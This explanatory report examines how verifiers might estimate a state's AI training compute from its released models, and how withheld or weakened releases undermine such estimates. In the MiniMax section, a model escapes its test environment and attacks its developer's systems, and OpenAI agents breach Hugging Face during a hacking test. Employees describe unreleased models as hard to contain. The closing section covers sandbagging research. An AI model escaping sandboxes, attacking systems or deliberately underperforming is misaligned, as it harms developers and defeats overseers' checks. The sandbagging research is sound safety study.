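# Withheld and Weakened AI Models: What a State's Released Models Reveal About Its Computing Power

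## How a state's AI models are used to estimate its computing power

Researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit how much computing power a state or company may use to train an AI model. Such an agreement needs a way to detect secret training. Inspectors could test the models a state has released, compare them with models whose developers have disclosed more, and estimate how much computing power the state used. But the state can keep its strongest model internal or publish a less capable version of a model, and the estimate is then based only on what the state chose to release.

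### What an agreement would limit

To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model's training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed.

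The research group Epoch AI keeps a public database of AI models, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out a rule of thumb for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes over the data

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Running the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four. Training a model with a trillion parameters on one pass over 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 operations (FLOP). A cluster of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, would need roughly a month to do this at 40% of peak speed. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50% of peak speed, according to Epoch AI.

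The formula doesn't always match the number of operations the chips perform. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run that a developer declares as 10^25 FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on the hardware. Negotiators would have to agree on which figure to use.

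Some laws already place extra duties on developers who train models above a compute threshold, but still allow the training. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the threshold as 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. Some draft treaties go further and set a compute ceiling, the largest training run the agreement allows. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals and found four with a strict ceiling: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. For scale, the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

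Compute is usually the quantity measured, mainly because it is easier to define and check than danger. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that nobody knows how to sort future AI development into dangerous and safe, and that large training runs currently serve as a rough stand-in. Compute also depends on highly specialised chips that only a few companies make, so a regulator can count them. The plain-language *Summary* of their paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, calls training compute a "useful, though imperfect, proxy" for capability.

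There is disagreement about how closely training compute tracks what a model can do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of ways to oversee large-scale computing, warns that even solid proof that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train doesn't show whether the rule addresses the actual risk. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish argued that rules should consider what models can do as well as their training compute. Anthropic now favours a regulatory threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If McCandlish is right, a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed several of the strongest models of 2026.

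### Why capability carries information about compute

When a developer trains a series of models in the same way, each with more compute than the last, performance tends to improve along a smooth curve. Researchers call this pattern a scaling law. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI found that most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP do little better than guessing, and that above that level each tenfold increase in compute adds around 12 percentage points. Someone who knows the curve can use a model's score to estimate how much compute its developer used to train it.

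Epoch AI uses benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models whose developers publish almost nothing about them. Its researchers collect models with known training compute and known scores on many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, then use it to estimate the undocumented model's compute from its score. They check whether the result stays similar when they leave out some of the scores, and they also take into account anything they know about the developer's resources. For a study of computing trends in China, Epoch AI filled in 11 missing compute figures this way, including those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

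A single test says little about compute at either end of the S-shaped curve. Models near the bottom score close to chance and models near the top answer almost every question correctly, so very different amounts of compute can produce the same score. Combining many benchmarks helps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere, describes a method for placing models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale.

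Differences in training method are a harder problem. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, and it changes quickly. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1-high, a related OpenAI model with additional training in step-by-step reasoning and more time to think before answering. The score on GPQA Diamond rose from 48% to 77% with a small amount of extra compute. Using the slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that 29-point gain would give an estimate of more than 200 times as much compute. Epoch AI therefore recommends fitting the curves only to models of similar efficiency. This is reasonable advice for commercial models whose makers publish some of their methods and hire from one another, but a verifier studying a secretive state may have little idea which models are similar.

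Estimates of training compute are imprecise even for models from well-known companies. Epoch AI gives its estimates one of three confidence labels, which mean that the true value should be within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate 90% of the time. It lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP with the least certain label, "Speculative". The accompanying note gives a narrower likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model could still be above or below a 10^26 ceiling.

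People close to the industry disagree by similar amounts. On November 30, 2026, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks put leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, McCandlish gave the figure of under 10^26 for most of that year's Claude models and added that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses. The two were not describing exactly the same models, and McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though the company cannot see their figures. Still, a gap of ten times or more for some of the world's most closely studied models suggests that estimates about a state that is trying to hide something will be unreliable.

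### From program compute to observed capability

Training compute belongs to one model. Program compute is all the computing that a state's or company's AI effort uses, including experiments, failed runs and models that nobody outside ever sees. Between program compute and what a tester can measure there are several steps:

program compute → best internal model → choice of what to release → observed capability

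The capability of a program's best internal model depends on the program's total computing power, the share of it used in a single training run, and algorithmic efficiency. The program's leaders may hold this model back, temporarily or permanently, in which case it is called a withheld model. They may also publish a weakened release, a public model that can do less than the version they keep. The release gap is the difference, in months or in capability, between the program's best model and the best one it has released. Outsiders test the public models, and the observed capability they measure depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do.

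The verifier has to work backward through all of this to estimate State X's compute. Most of what can go wrong (withholding, weakening and careless testing) makes a program look smaller than it is. But if State X trains more efficiently than the verifier assumes, the verifier will overestimate its compute.

It is easy to slide between three different figures here. One is the training compute of a released model. Another is the compute of the largest run the program has carried out, which is the figure a compute ceiling restricts. The last is program compute. They always stand in this order:

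released model ≤ largest run ≤ program compute

These figures can differ widely, and one can fall while another rises. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. OpenAI had found that extra training after the main run, which teaches a model to reason, brought more improvement for the money. Its spending on computing for research and development still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A tester who had seen only GPT-5 and estimated its training compute perfectly would have underestimated OpenAI's largest training run.

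*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on research computing with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models. Those runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Three companies is a small sample, and none of them was trying to hide its computing power from an inspector.

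A state or company can have an enormous computing program even if theLLM-training figure for each released model is low, as Anthropic's spending shows. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size costs between $120 million and $560 million, given the chip speeds, utilisation and rental prices that Denain and Wu assume. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026 was almost $10 billion, according to an entry in Epoch AI's *Publications*. Much of that goes on serving customers, but the total would have paid for at least 17 such runs.

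### How verification researchers classify the method

Lists of verification methods mostly leave out estimating a state's computing power from its AI models. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways of detecting forbidden training runs or data centres. Some need no permission from the suspected state, such as satellite images, whistleblowers, and energy, customs and financial records. Others depend on inspections or on rules about chip design. None involves testing the state's models. Koopmanschap and Barten, who sorted the measures in eight proposals, divide the ways of finding hidden computing capacity into physical detection and information gathering from human sources, with no category for the capabilities of released models.

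One of the eight proposals that Scher and Thiergart sorted, external deployment monitoring, does contain the idea. Outsiders infer the approximate capability of the AI systems a state has deployed by talking to the systems directly or by looking at their economic effects and at how much work has been automated. Scher and Thiergart rate the method's feasibility as medium, with one to three years of development, meaning that it needs some new technology which fewer than 200 experts could probably produce in a year. They have low confidence in most of these ratings.

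The paper lists external deployment monitoring in its table of methods for evaluating models, as a form of intelligence gathering. It does not list it among the methods for locating chips or for checking that known chips are not running a large training job. The paper therefore presents the method as a way to learn what a state's AI can do. Estimating how much compute the state used is an additional step, and it raises all the problems with efficiency described above.

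Scher and Thiergart list the monitoring of internal deployment separately. It covers systems that a state keeps secret and uses only in-house, and it relies on cyber espionage and on human sources such as spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews. They call it more difficult than monitoring systems in public use, although they give the espionage version the same rating (medium, one to three years).

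They also give two different views of how much a state's public models would reveal. In favour of external monitoring, they argue that states would probably deploy powerful systems widely because the economic benefits could be massive. Elsewhere in the same table, when discussing re-running tests on a public model to check that it is the one inspectors saw, they expect that frontier models under an international agreement would more likely stay internal, "with publicly available capabilities lagging behind". The second view seems the safer assumption about a state that is breaking an agreement, since a public model above the ceiling would be evidence against the state. MIRI's *Summary* drops deployment monitoring and keeps only evaluations that the tested state takes part in.

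The omissions are probably deliberate, or at least follow from the question these researchers ask. Wasil and colleagues assume a party that is actively hiding its training, and such a party can choose not to release the resulting model. Still, testing a public model is cheap and needs no inspectors or consent. By Wasil and colleagues' criteria, it would belong with satellite imagery among the methods a state can use on its own. It could be worth doing even if it catches only careless violators, provided nobody treats a clean result as proof of compliance.

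### The example of State X

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and State X, a party to the agreement, releases a new model. Foreign testers run it on a broad set of benchmarks, and its results match those of a reference model that a developer in another country trained two years earlier. That developer has published the reference model's training compute, which was 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or three times the limit.

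One of the other parties accuses State X of a violation because the only documented model at this level took three times the permitted compute. State X replies that its engineers had two more years of research to draw on and reached the same level with a training run below the limit. A third government is more concerned about what else State X may have trained, and asks why anyone assumes the released model is its best. Has State X broken the agreement?

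## Models that are built but not released

The third government wants to know whether the model State X released is its best. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had stronger models than the ones they had released, and the public could not test those stronger models.

There are four main kinds of withheld model:

- a model that the developer delays, usually to test it or to build safeguards, but plans to release
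- a model that the developer shares only with users it has vetted
- a model that the developer keeps for internal use for good
- a model that the developer holds back or withdraws because a government has ordered it to

A model can move from one group to another, and outsiders often can't tell which group it belongs to because the developer may not have decided yet. Some delay is normal. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for "weeks or months" before a possible release.

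### Delayed models

On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reports that the company tested the model under the rules for human contestants. The model had two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet, and had to write its proofs in ordinary language. It solved five of the six problems.

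OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the time that GPT-5 was coming soon but that the company didn't plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability "for many months" (quoted on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation). GPT-5 came out in early August.

Before July 19, outsiders had no way to know about the olympiad model. After that, they could read its solutions but couldn't give it problems of their own. Anyone who tested GPT-5 in August and took it for OpenAI's best model would have been wrong, although in this case OpenAI had warned them. Altman also said that the olympiad model used new research techniques, so its lead over GPT-5 may not have come from a larger training run.

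In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney argued that AI systems "considerably ahead" of public ones increasingly stay hidden inside companies, and used the olympiad model as their example. One announced model was weak evidence of a general trend, but several more cases followed in 2026.

OpenAI used Astra to solve mathematical problems before releasing the model. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted on August 1 that OpenAI had published solutions to ten problems for which mathematicians had made no progress on the main result in at least a decade. OpenAI credited an internal version of Astra, which it called its next major model. The public therefore learned from the proofs that the model existed and was good at mathematics.

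Six days later, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities under its safety policy. A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

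On August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for its latest models. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organisations, and paying customers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

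About five weeks passed between the first public sign of Astra and its release. OpenAI had the model for longer than that, but hasn't said how much longer. OpenAI was also still working on the model during those weeks, so it wasn't simply holding back a finished product.

The launch did not close OpenAI's release gap either. On August 28, the company restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 8, five days after the launch, it announced a major mathematical result from a model it had not released.

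### Models shared only with vetted users

Developers have withheld language models from the public because of what the models might do since at least 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi considers GPT-2 the only model before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that a developer at first didn't release to the public at all. The olympiad model is arguably another, though OpenAI presented it as an experiment and never as a product.

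Anthropic gave its staff the first early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour internal review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. The date comes from the model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its tests and risks that Anthropic published on April 7. Anthropic announced at the same time that it would not make the model generally available, largely because of its hacking abilities. It gave access to partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. Maheshwari and colleagues describe the model as available internally for at least six weeks before the announcement, which matches these dates.

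The public had learned of the model earlier by accident. On March 26, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left a draft announcement and close to 3,000 other unpublished files in an unsecured online data store. According to the draft, training was complete. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that early customers were already trying the model.

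For the 30 days before the leak, Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest Anthropic model that outsiders knew about. Anthropic later described the new model's benchmark scores as "a striking leap" over it, so an estimate of the company's abilities based on Opus 4.6 would have been too low. Between the leak and April 7, outsiders had only the company's claims. After April 7, they had hundreds of pages of test results. Several outside groups, including government organisations, had tested the model themselves, but everyone else had to trust the reported scores.

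The leaked draft also described the model as larger than Anthropic's Opus models, which suggests that it took more compute to train, as larger models usually do. McCandlish placed "most", not all, of the year's Claude models below 10^26 FLOP, so Mythos Preview could be an exception. Anthropic has published nothing that confirms this or rules it out.

A stronger model reached the public on June 9. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two configurations with the same weights (trained parameters). Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 had those safeguards lifted and went only to trusted partners. The system card describes a new model that scored modestly higher than Mythos Preview on hacking tests, although some news reports treated Fable 5 as the public version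 of the model Anthropic had announced in April.

### Models withdrawn on a government's order

On June 12, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, the order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but disagreed that this justified withdrawing the model.

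Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies in late June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

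Withdrawing Fable 5 hid very little because outsiders had already used it, the system card was public, and Anthropic announced the order within hours. Anyone who had tested the model before June 12 could keep using those results. If the order had come before release and Anthropic had been told to keep it secret, outsiders would have had no scores and might not have known that the model existed.

The order would also have been awkward for a verifier because it was aimed at foreign nationals, and most of the people testing a state's models to check an agreement would be foreign.

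### Models kept for internal use

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, expected companies to use future systems this way for long periods, perhaps for the systems' entire working lives. A company could use such a model to speed up its own research without showing it to competitors or regulators.

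The best public evidence of internal models in 2026 came from mathematics. On August 10, Anthropic disclosed in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that "an unreleased research version of Claude" had made progress on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The model had tried to prove the hypothesis itself and failed.

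In September, OpenAI used an unreleased model to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize (Willison, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, 2026). On October 6, it released 722 papers with AI-made solutions (Palazzolo, *How OpenAI Beat Math*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an "internal frontier model" and links that phrase to the Navier–Stokes announcement, so the same model probably produced both.

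On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge published millions of lines of computer-checkable code with it. In the remarks quoted there, he credited only "Claude", which is also the name of Anthropic's public models. Four days later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that Alpöge had used an unreleased research version of Claude.

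Proofs are unusually good evidence of what a withheld model can do, because anyone with the right training or software can check them without access to the model. They are weaker evidence of how the developer produced them. When OpenAI published its ten August results, it put the cost, as Willison read the announcement, at less than $2,000 per problem at an existing model's prices. He pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them.

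OpenAI ran 10,000 AI agents on Navier–Stokes, according to Kakaes in *Transformation*, a newsletter about AI and mathematics. Running that many takes a lot of computing power, which counts as program compute rather than as any model's training compute. A rival that sees only the proof can't easily tell whether it came from a much better model or from running a somewhat better one on a very large scale. The rival could learn something by running public models with a similar amount of computing power and seeing how far they get.

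Another internal model became known because of a security breach. During a hacking test that OpenAI ran in the summer of 2026, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported that another, which OpenAI had never released or publicly named, also played a key role and that OpenAI had since deactivated it. This is the clearest known example of a model that will probably never be released.

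Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some researchers thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

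Another option under discussion was to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. Outsiders might then have access only to products for particular fields, such as science or business. A verifier would have to assess the model from those products, and a product for one field would show little of what the model can do in others.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In the answers Mills reports, neither company disputes that the gap exists.

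Her report is the most direct evidence about the size of the gap in late 2026, but its sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. Alarmed employees may also overstate the models' abilities. But she had many sources at two companies, and the mathematical results fit their account.

### How outsiders found out

In nearly all of these cases, the developer chose to tell the public. OpenAI announced the olympiad model and Astra, and both companies announced the mathematical results. Anthropic published the government's order on the day it arrived. The two exceptions are Mythos Preview, which leaked 12 days before Anthropic announced it, and the unnamed model in the Hugging Face breach.

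The known cases are a poor sample for estimating the typical release gap. If a developer keeps a model in-house for two years and never mentions it, the model won't appear in any list, so the longest gaps are the most likely to be missing. The known dates also tend to cover only part of each gap. Companies often demonstrate a model shortly before it goes on sale, as OpenAI did with Astra, and outsiders don't know how many months the company had the model before that.

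The known cases are also somewhat biased toward long delays. Companies announce their most impressive unreleased models and delay the most dangerous ones for longer, while an ordinary model that spends three weeks in testing before its release gets no news coverage. For American companies, the typical delay could be shorter than in the famous cases, even if the longest delays remain unknown. Those unknown cases matter far more for a state that wants to conceal its best model, because they most resemble its own.

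### How long the gap lasts

There appears to be no public dataset of the time between the end of training and release. The cases above give a handful of intervals:

| Model | First known date | Later date | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026: staff begin using an early version | April 7: Anthropic announces it | 6 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | June 9: Anthropic releases a stronger model to the public | 15 weeks |
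| Astra | August 1, 2026: proofs by an internal version are public | September 3: first release | almost 5 weeks |
| OpenAI's model for the Navier–Stokes problem | September 8, 2026: OpenAI announces the result | November 24: still unreleased | at least 11 weeks |
| Anthropic's research version of Claude | August 10, 2026: Anthropic discloses it | November 24: still unreleased | at least 15 weeks |

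The last row depends on the assumption that Claude in August and Claude in November were the same model, or at least that the later one was developed from the earlier one. The table omits the olympiad model because the only timing OpenAI gave in advance was "many months."

These data are poor. Only Mythos Preview has a starting date from inside the company, February 24, when staff received an early version. If training continued after that date and was complete by March 26, as the leaked draft said, then between 12 days and six weeks passed from the end of training to the announcement. For the other models, the delay is measured from when the public first heard of them.

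"The end of training" is also hard to define. Developers save versions of a model at many points and use some of them while training continues. An agreement that required states to report this interval would first have to specify which version marks the end of training.

These intervals describe how long a single model was delayed, while the release gap compares a program's best model with its best released one on a given date. The gap shrinks on the day of a release and grows again when the next internal model is ready. A verifier who tests State X's newest released model just after its launch will usually get a more accurate estimate than one who tests the same model several months later.

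### Converting months into capability

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, explains that researchers first time human experts on a range of tasks. They then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer.

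In November 2026, METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If an internal model is ahead of the best public one by a given number of months, its time horizon should be longer by a factor of

2^(months ÷ 3.6)

With a six-month gap, a state's internal model could handle tasks about 3.2 times as long as its public model could. If the public model could complete ten-hour tasks half the time, the internal model could complete tasks of about 32 hours just as often. The six weeks between internal use and the announcement of Mythos Preview correspond to a factor of 1.3, and 15 weeks to a factor of 1.9. A one-year gap would mean a factor of ten.

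The conversion assumes, among other things, that withheld models follow the same trend as those METR has measured. If a company's internal models speed up its research, its real lead may be larger than the number of months suggests. Mills heard the description "far more powerful", which seems strong for a factor of two, so either the gap was longer than the known dates show, internal progress was faster, or the sources were speaking loosely.

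The calculation also assumes that the current pace is constant. With a doubling time of seven months, a six-month gap would give a factor of only 1.8. For the olympiad model in 2025, the right doubling time is the one that applied then.

METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI ability accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A factor of 3.2 in the length of software tasks is therefore weak evidence of how much better a model would be at, for example, planning a military operation.

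A factor of 3.2 in task length also does not mean 3.2 times as much training compute, because some of the progress in any six months comes from better training methods.

If State X delayed its models for about as long as the American companies did in the dated cases, its best model could probably handle tasks about twice as long as its released model can. But those companies had reason to release quickly, because they were competing for customers and wanted credit for their results. State X could withhold a model for a year, which at METR's rate would make its internal time horizon ten times as long as its public one. Foreign testers would get the same scores from the released model in either case.

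## Models released with less than their full ability

A state can hide how good its best model is without keeping the model secret. It can publish a weakened release, which does less than the version it keeps, so that foreign testers get real scores that understate the better version's ability.

Whenever a developer releases a weakened model, it withholds the stronger version. But outsiders can test a close relative of the withheld model, which they couldn't do with OpenAI's olympiad model. With enough access, they can sometimes recover part of what the developer suppressed, or notice that something is missing.

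### What counts as a weakened release

Most commercial models refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Such a model still has the ability, but its developer has trained it to decline or has put a filter in front of it, so refusals alone don't make it a weakened release. Testers can usually see that a model has refused, so they know a score is missing. A weakened model attempts the task and does badly, which looks the same as never having learned it.

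Small models sold at a low price aren't weakened releases either. The developer usually also sells a larger model, which testers can use instead. If the larger model isn't on sale, it is an ordinary withheld model, and the small one is weak evidence of what the larger one can do.

Limits on reasoning time are harder to classify. Suppose the public version of a model must answer within a minute, while the developer's staff can let it reason for a day. Both versions have the same weights and took the same compute to train, but the public version can do less. It fits the definition if outsiders can't lift the limit. If they can pay for more time, the tester just needs a larger budget. At Epoch AI's slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, a time limit that lowered a model's score on GPQA Diamond by 12 points would make its training compute look ten times smaller.

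A developer could also publish a version saved partway through training. That fits the definition too, but it causes a different error. The published version took less compute than the full run, so a tester could estimate its training compute correctly and still underestimate the compute used in the full run.

If a developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data, the model may never learn the dangerous ability. Unless the developer also trains a version with that material, it has no stronger model than the public one, so the public model is not a weakened release.

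Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are another borderline case. Fable 5's safeguards meant that the public could do less with it than Anthropic's trusted partners could do with Mythos 5. But the two have the same weights and should have scored about the same on tests outside the blocked areas. For estimating compute, it makes more sense to treat Fable 5 as a model that refuses requests. A tester who counted every blocked answer as a failure would underestimate the model, even though Anthropic had described both configurations in the same public document.

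### What MiniMax restricted in M4

The Chinese company MiniMax launched its M4 model on December 3, 2026. In its announcement, MiniMax calls M4 the most intelligent model it has trained and places it at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models in coding, chip design, finance and several other fields. TechNode reports that customers can use M4 through MiniMax's coding product or connect their own software to it (*MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support*, 2026). MiniMax plans to publish the weights after internal and external safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks.

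MiniMax restricted some of M4's abilities in the general release and will provide them separately to a limited set of "compliant domestic research institutions", Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run Global Times. MiniMax said that during training and testing, M4 had broken published encryption schemes with no previously reported breaks, and had found and fixed serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. M4 had also combined several flaws to escape its test environment and attack the company's own systems, which led MiniMax to strengthen its defences.

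CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) reports that the public M4 is worse at hacking than the full model, and that MiniMax will offer the complete "cyber edition" only to research institutions it has vetted. CoinLab is a cryptocurrency news site that took the story from another outlet, so it is a weak source, but the details fit Ma's article.

Neither article explains whether MiniMax changed the weights or only blocked certain requests. If it only blocked requests, M4 is closer to Fable 5 than to a weakened release in the strict sense. MiniMax plans to publish the weights, which makes it more likely that it will have changed them by then, because a filter on its own servers would not affect copies that people download and run themselves.

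M4 may also be weaker than some of MiniMax's internal models for a reason unrelated to safety. MiniMax trained specialist models in 28 fields and then merged them into M4. Some specialists may still be better than M4 in their own fields, even if MiniMax never meant to hide a stronger model.

### The model MiniMax keeps internal

On November 20, two weeks before the launch, MiniMax published results from what it calls an "internal-only research model", or MIM. The company's researchers used MIM to attack encryption schemes, including entries in competitions run by NIST, the US standards agency. The test set included 135 publicly reviewed schemes with no known practical attack.

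MIM attacked Waterfall-256, a method for computing a short fingerprint of a message. Such a method fails if someone can find two messages with the same fingerprint. Earlier attacks on Waterfall-256 were only theoretical, but MIM's found matching pairs in 0.045 seconds on a single processor core. Against another scheme, LOCKER, MIM reduced a calculation that needed a 42-petabyte table to one that needed 58 megabytes, and recovered the secret in two seconds.

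According to CoinLab, MiniMax stresses that these are competition and research designs, and that MIM hasn't broken the standards that are in everyday use. The attack code is public, so outsiders can check the results, as they could with the mathematical proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders can't download MIM or buy access to it, but qualified researchers can apply for access by email.

MIM could be an earlier or unrestricted version of M4. MiniMax says both models have broken published encryption schemes, and the two announcements came only 13 days apart. If MIM is instead a separate model, MiniMax has both weakened its public model and withheld another.

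### What a tester of the public M4 would conclude

凤凰网's *新王MiniMax M4突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) is a review of M4 that the Chinese news portal republished from the technology site ifanr. The reviewers asked M4 to build games and 3D scenes, prepare a board presentation, write a long market report and edit photographs. In one of the longer tasks, M4 took an hour and a half to build a website component that shows ticket buyers the view from almost 50,000 stadium seats. Another Chinese model of similar size took three and a half hours.

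The reviewers rated M4 above all earlier Chinese models in overall ability. They considered it level with leading foreign models at building web interfaces, but somewhat weaker than Google's Gemini 4 models. The review doesn't mention the restricted abilities, and none of its tasks would have revealed them.

Tests of the released version of M4 could still give a roughly correct measure of general ability. Antipov (2026) reports in *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков* that MiniMax itself admits M4 is well behind the most advanced foreign models. If the tests were broad, the released and full versions would probably give similar estimates of M4's training compute. Tests of the released version would be a much less accurate guide to how dangerous MiniMax's technology is, because the missing abilities are the dangerous ones.

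In this case the developer announced the restriction. Ma writes that, among other Chinese companies, DeepSeek has set stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models, and Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have reportedly added restrictions against misuse. Foreign testers should now assume that a leading Chinese model may score unusually low in hacking or biology for reasons unrelated to how much compute it took to train. State X could make the same kind of change without announcing it.

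### Testing with queries only

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, whether the model or its developer is responsible. Most studies use models whose hidden abilities the researchers already know, so they can tell how much of those abilities a detection method has found. A verifier studying State X's models doesn't know their full abilities, so can't make that comparison. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is defined relative to the model's true capability, which may be unknown.

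In that study, the researchers gave models data-analysis questions with and without a note warning that a high score would lead to the removal of some of the model's abilities. A model that does worse with the warning is probably sandbagging. This comparison can't detect a model whose developer has weakened it under all conditions, since it would do equally badly with or without the note.

In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, two leading models of the time, to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge. Both did, while keeping most of their performance on general questions. The researchers also got models to aim for particular scores, but had only mediocre success in making a strong model imitate a weaker one's answers.

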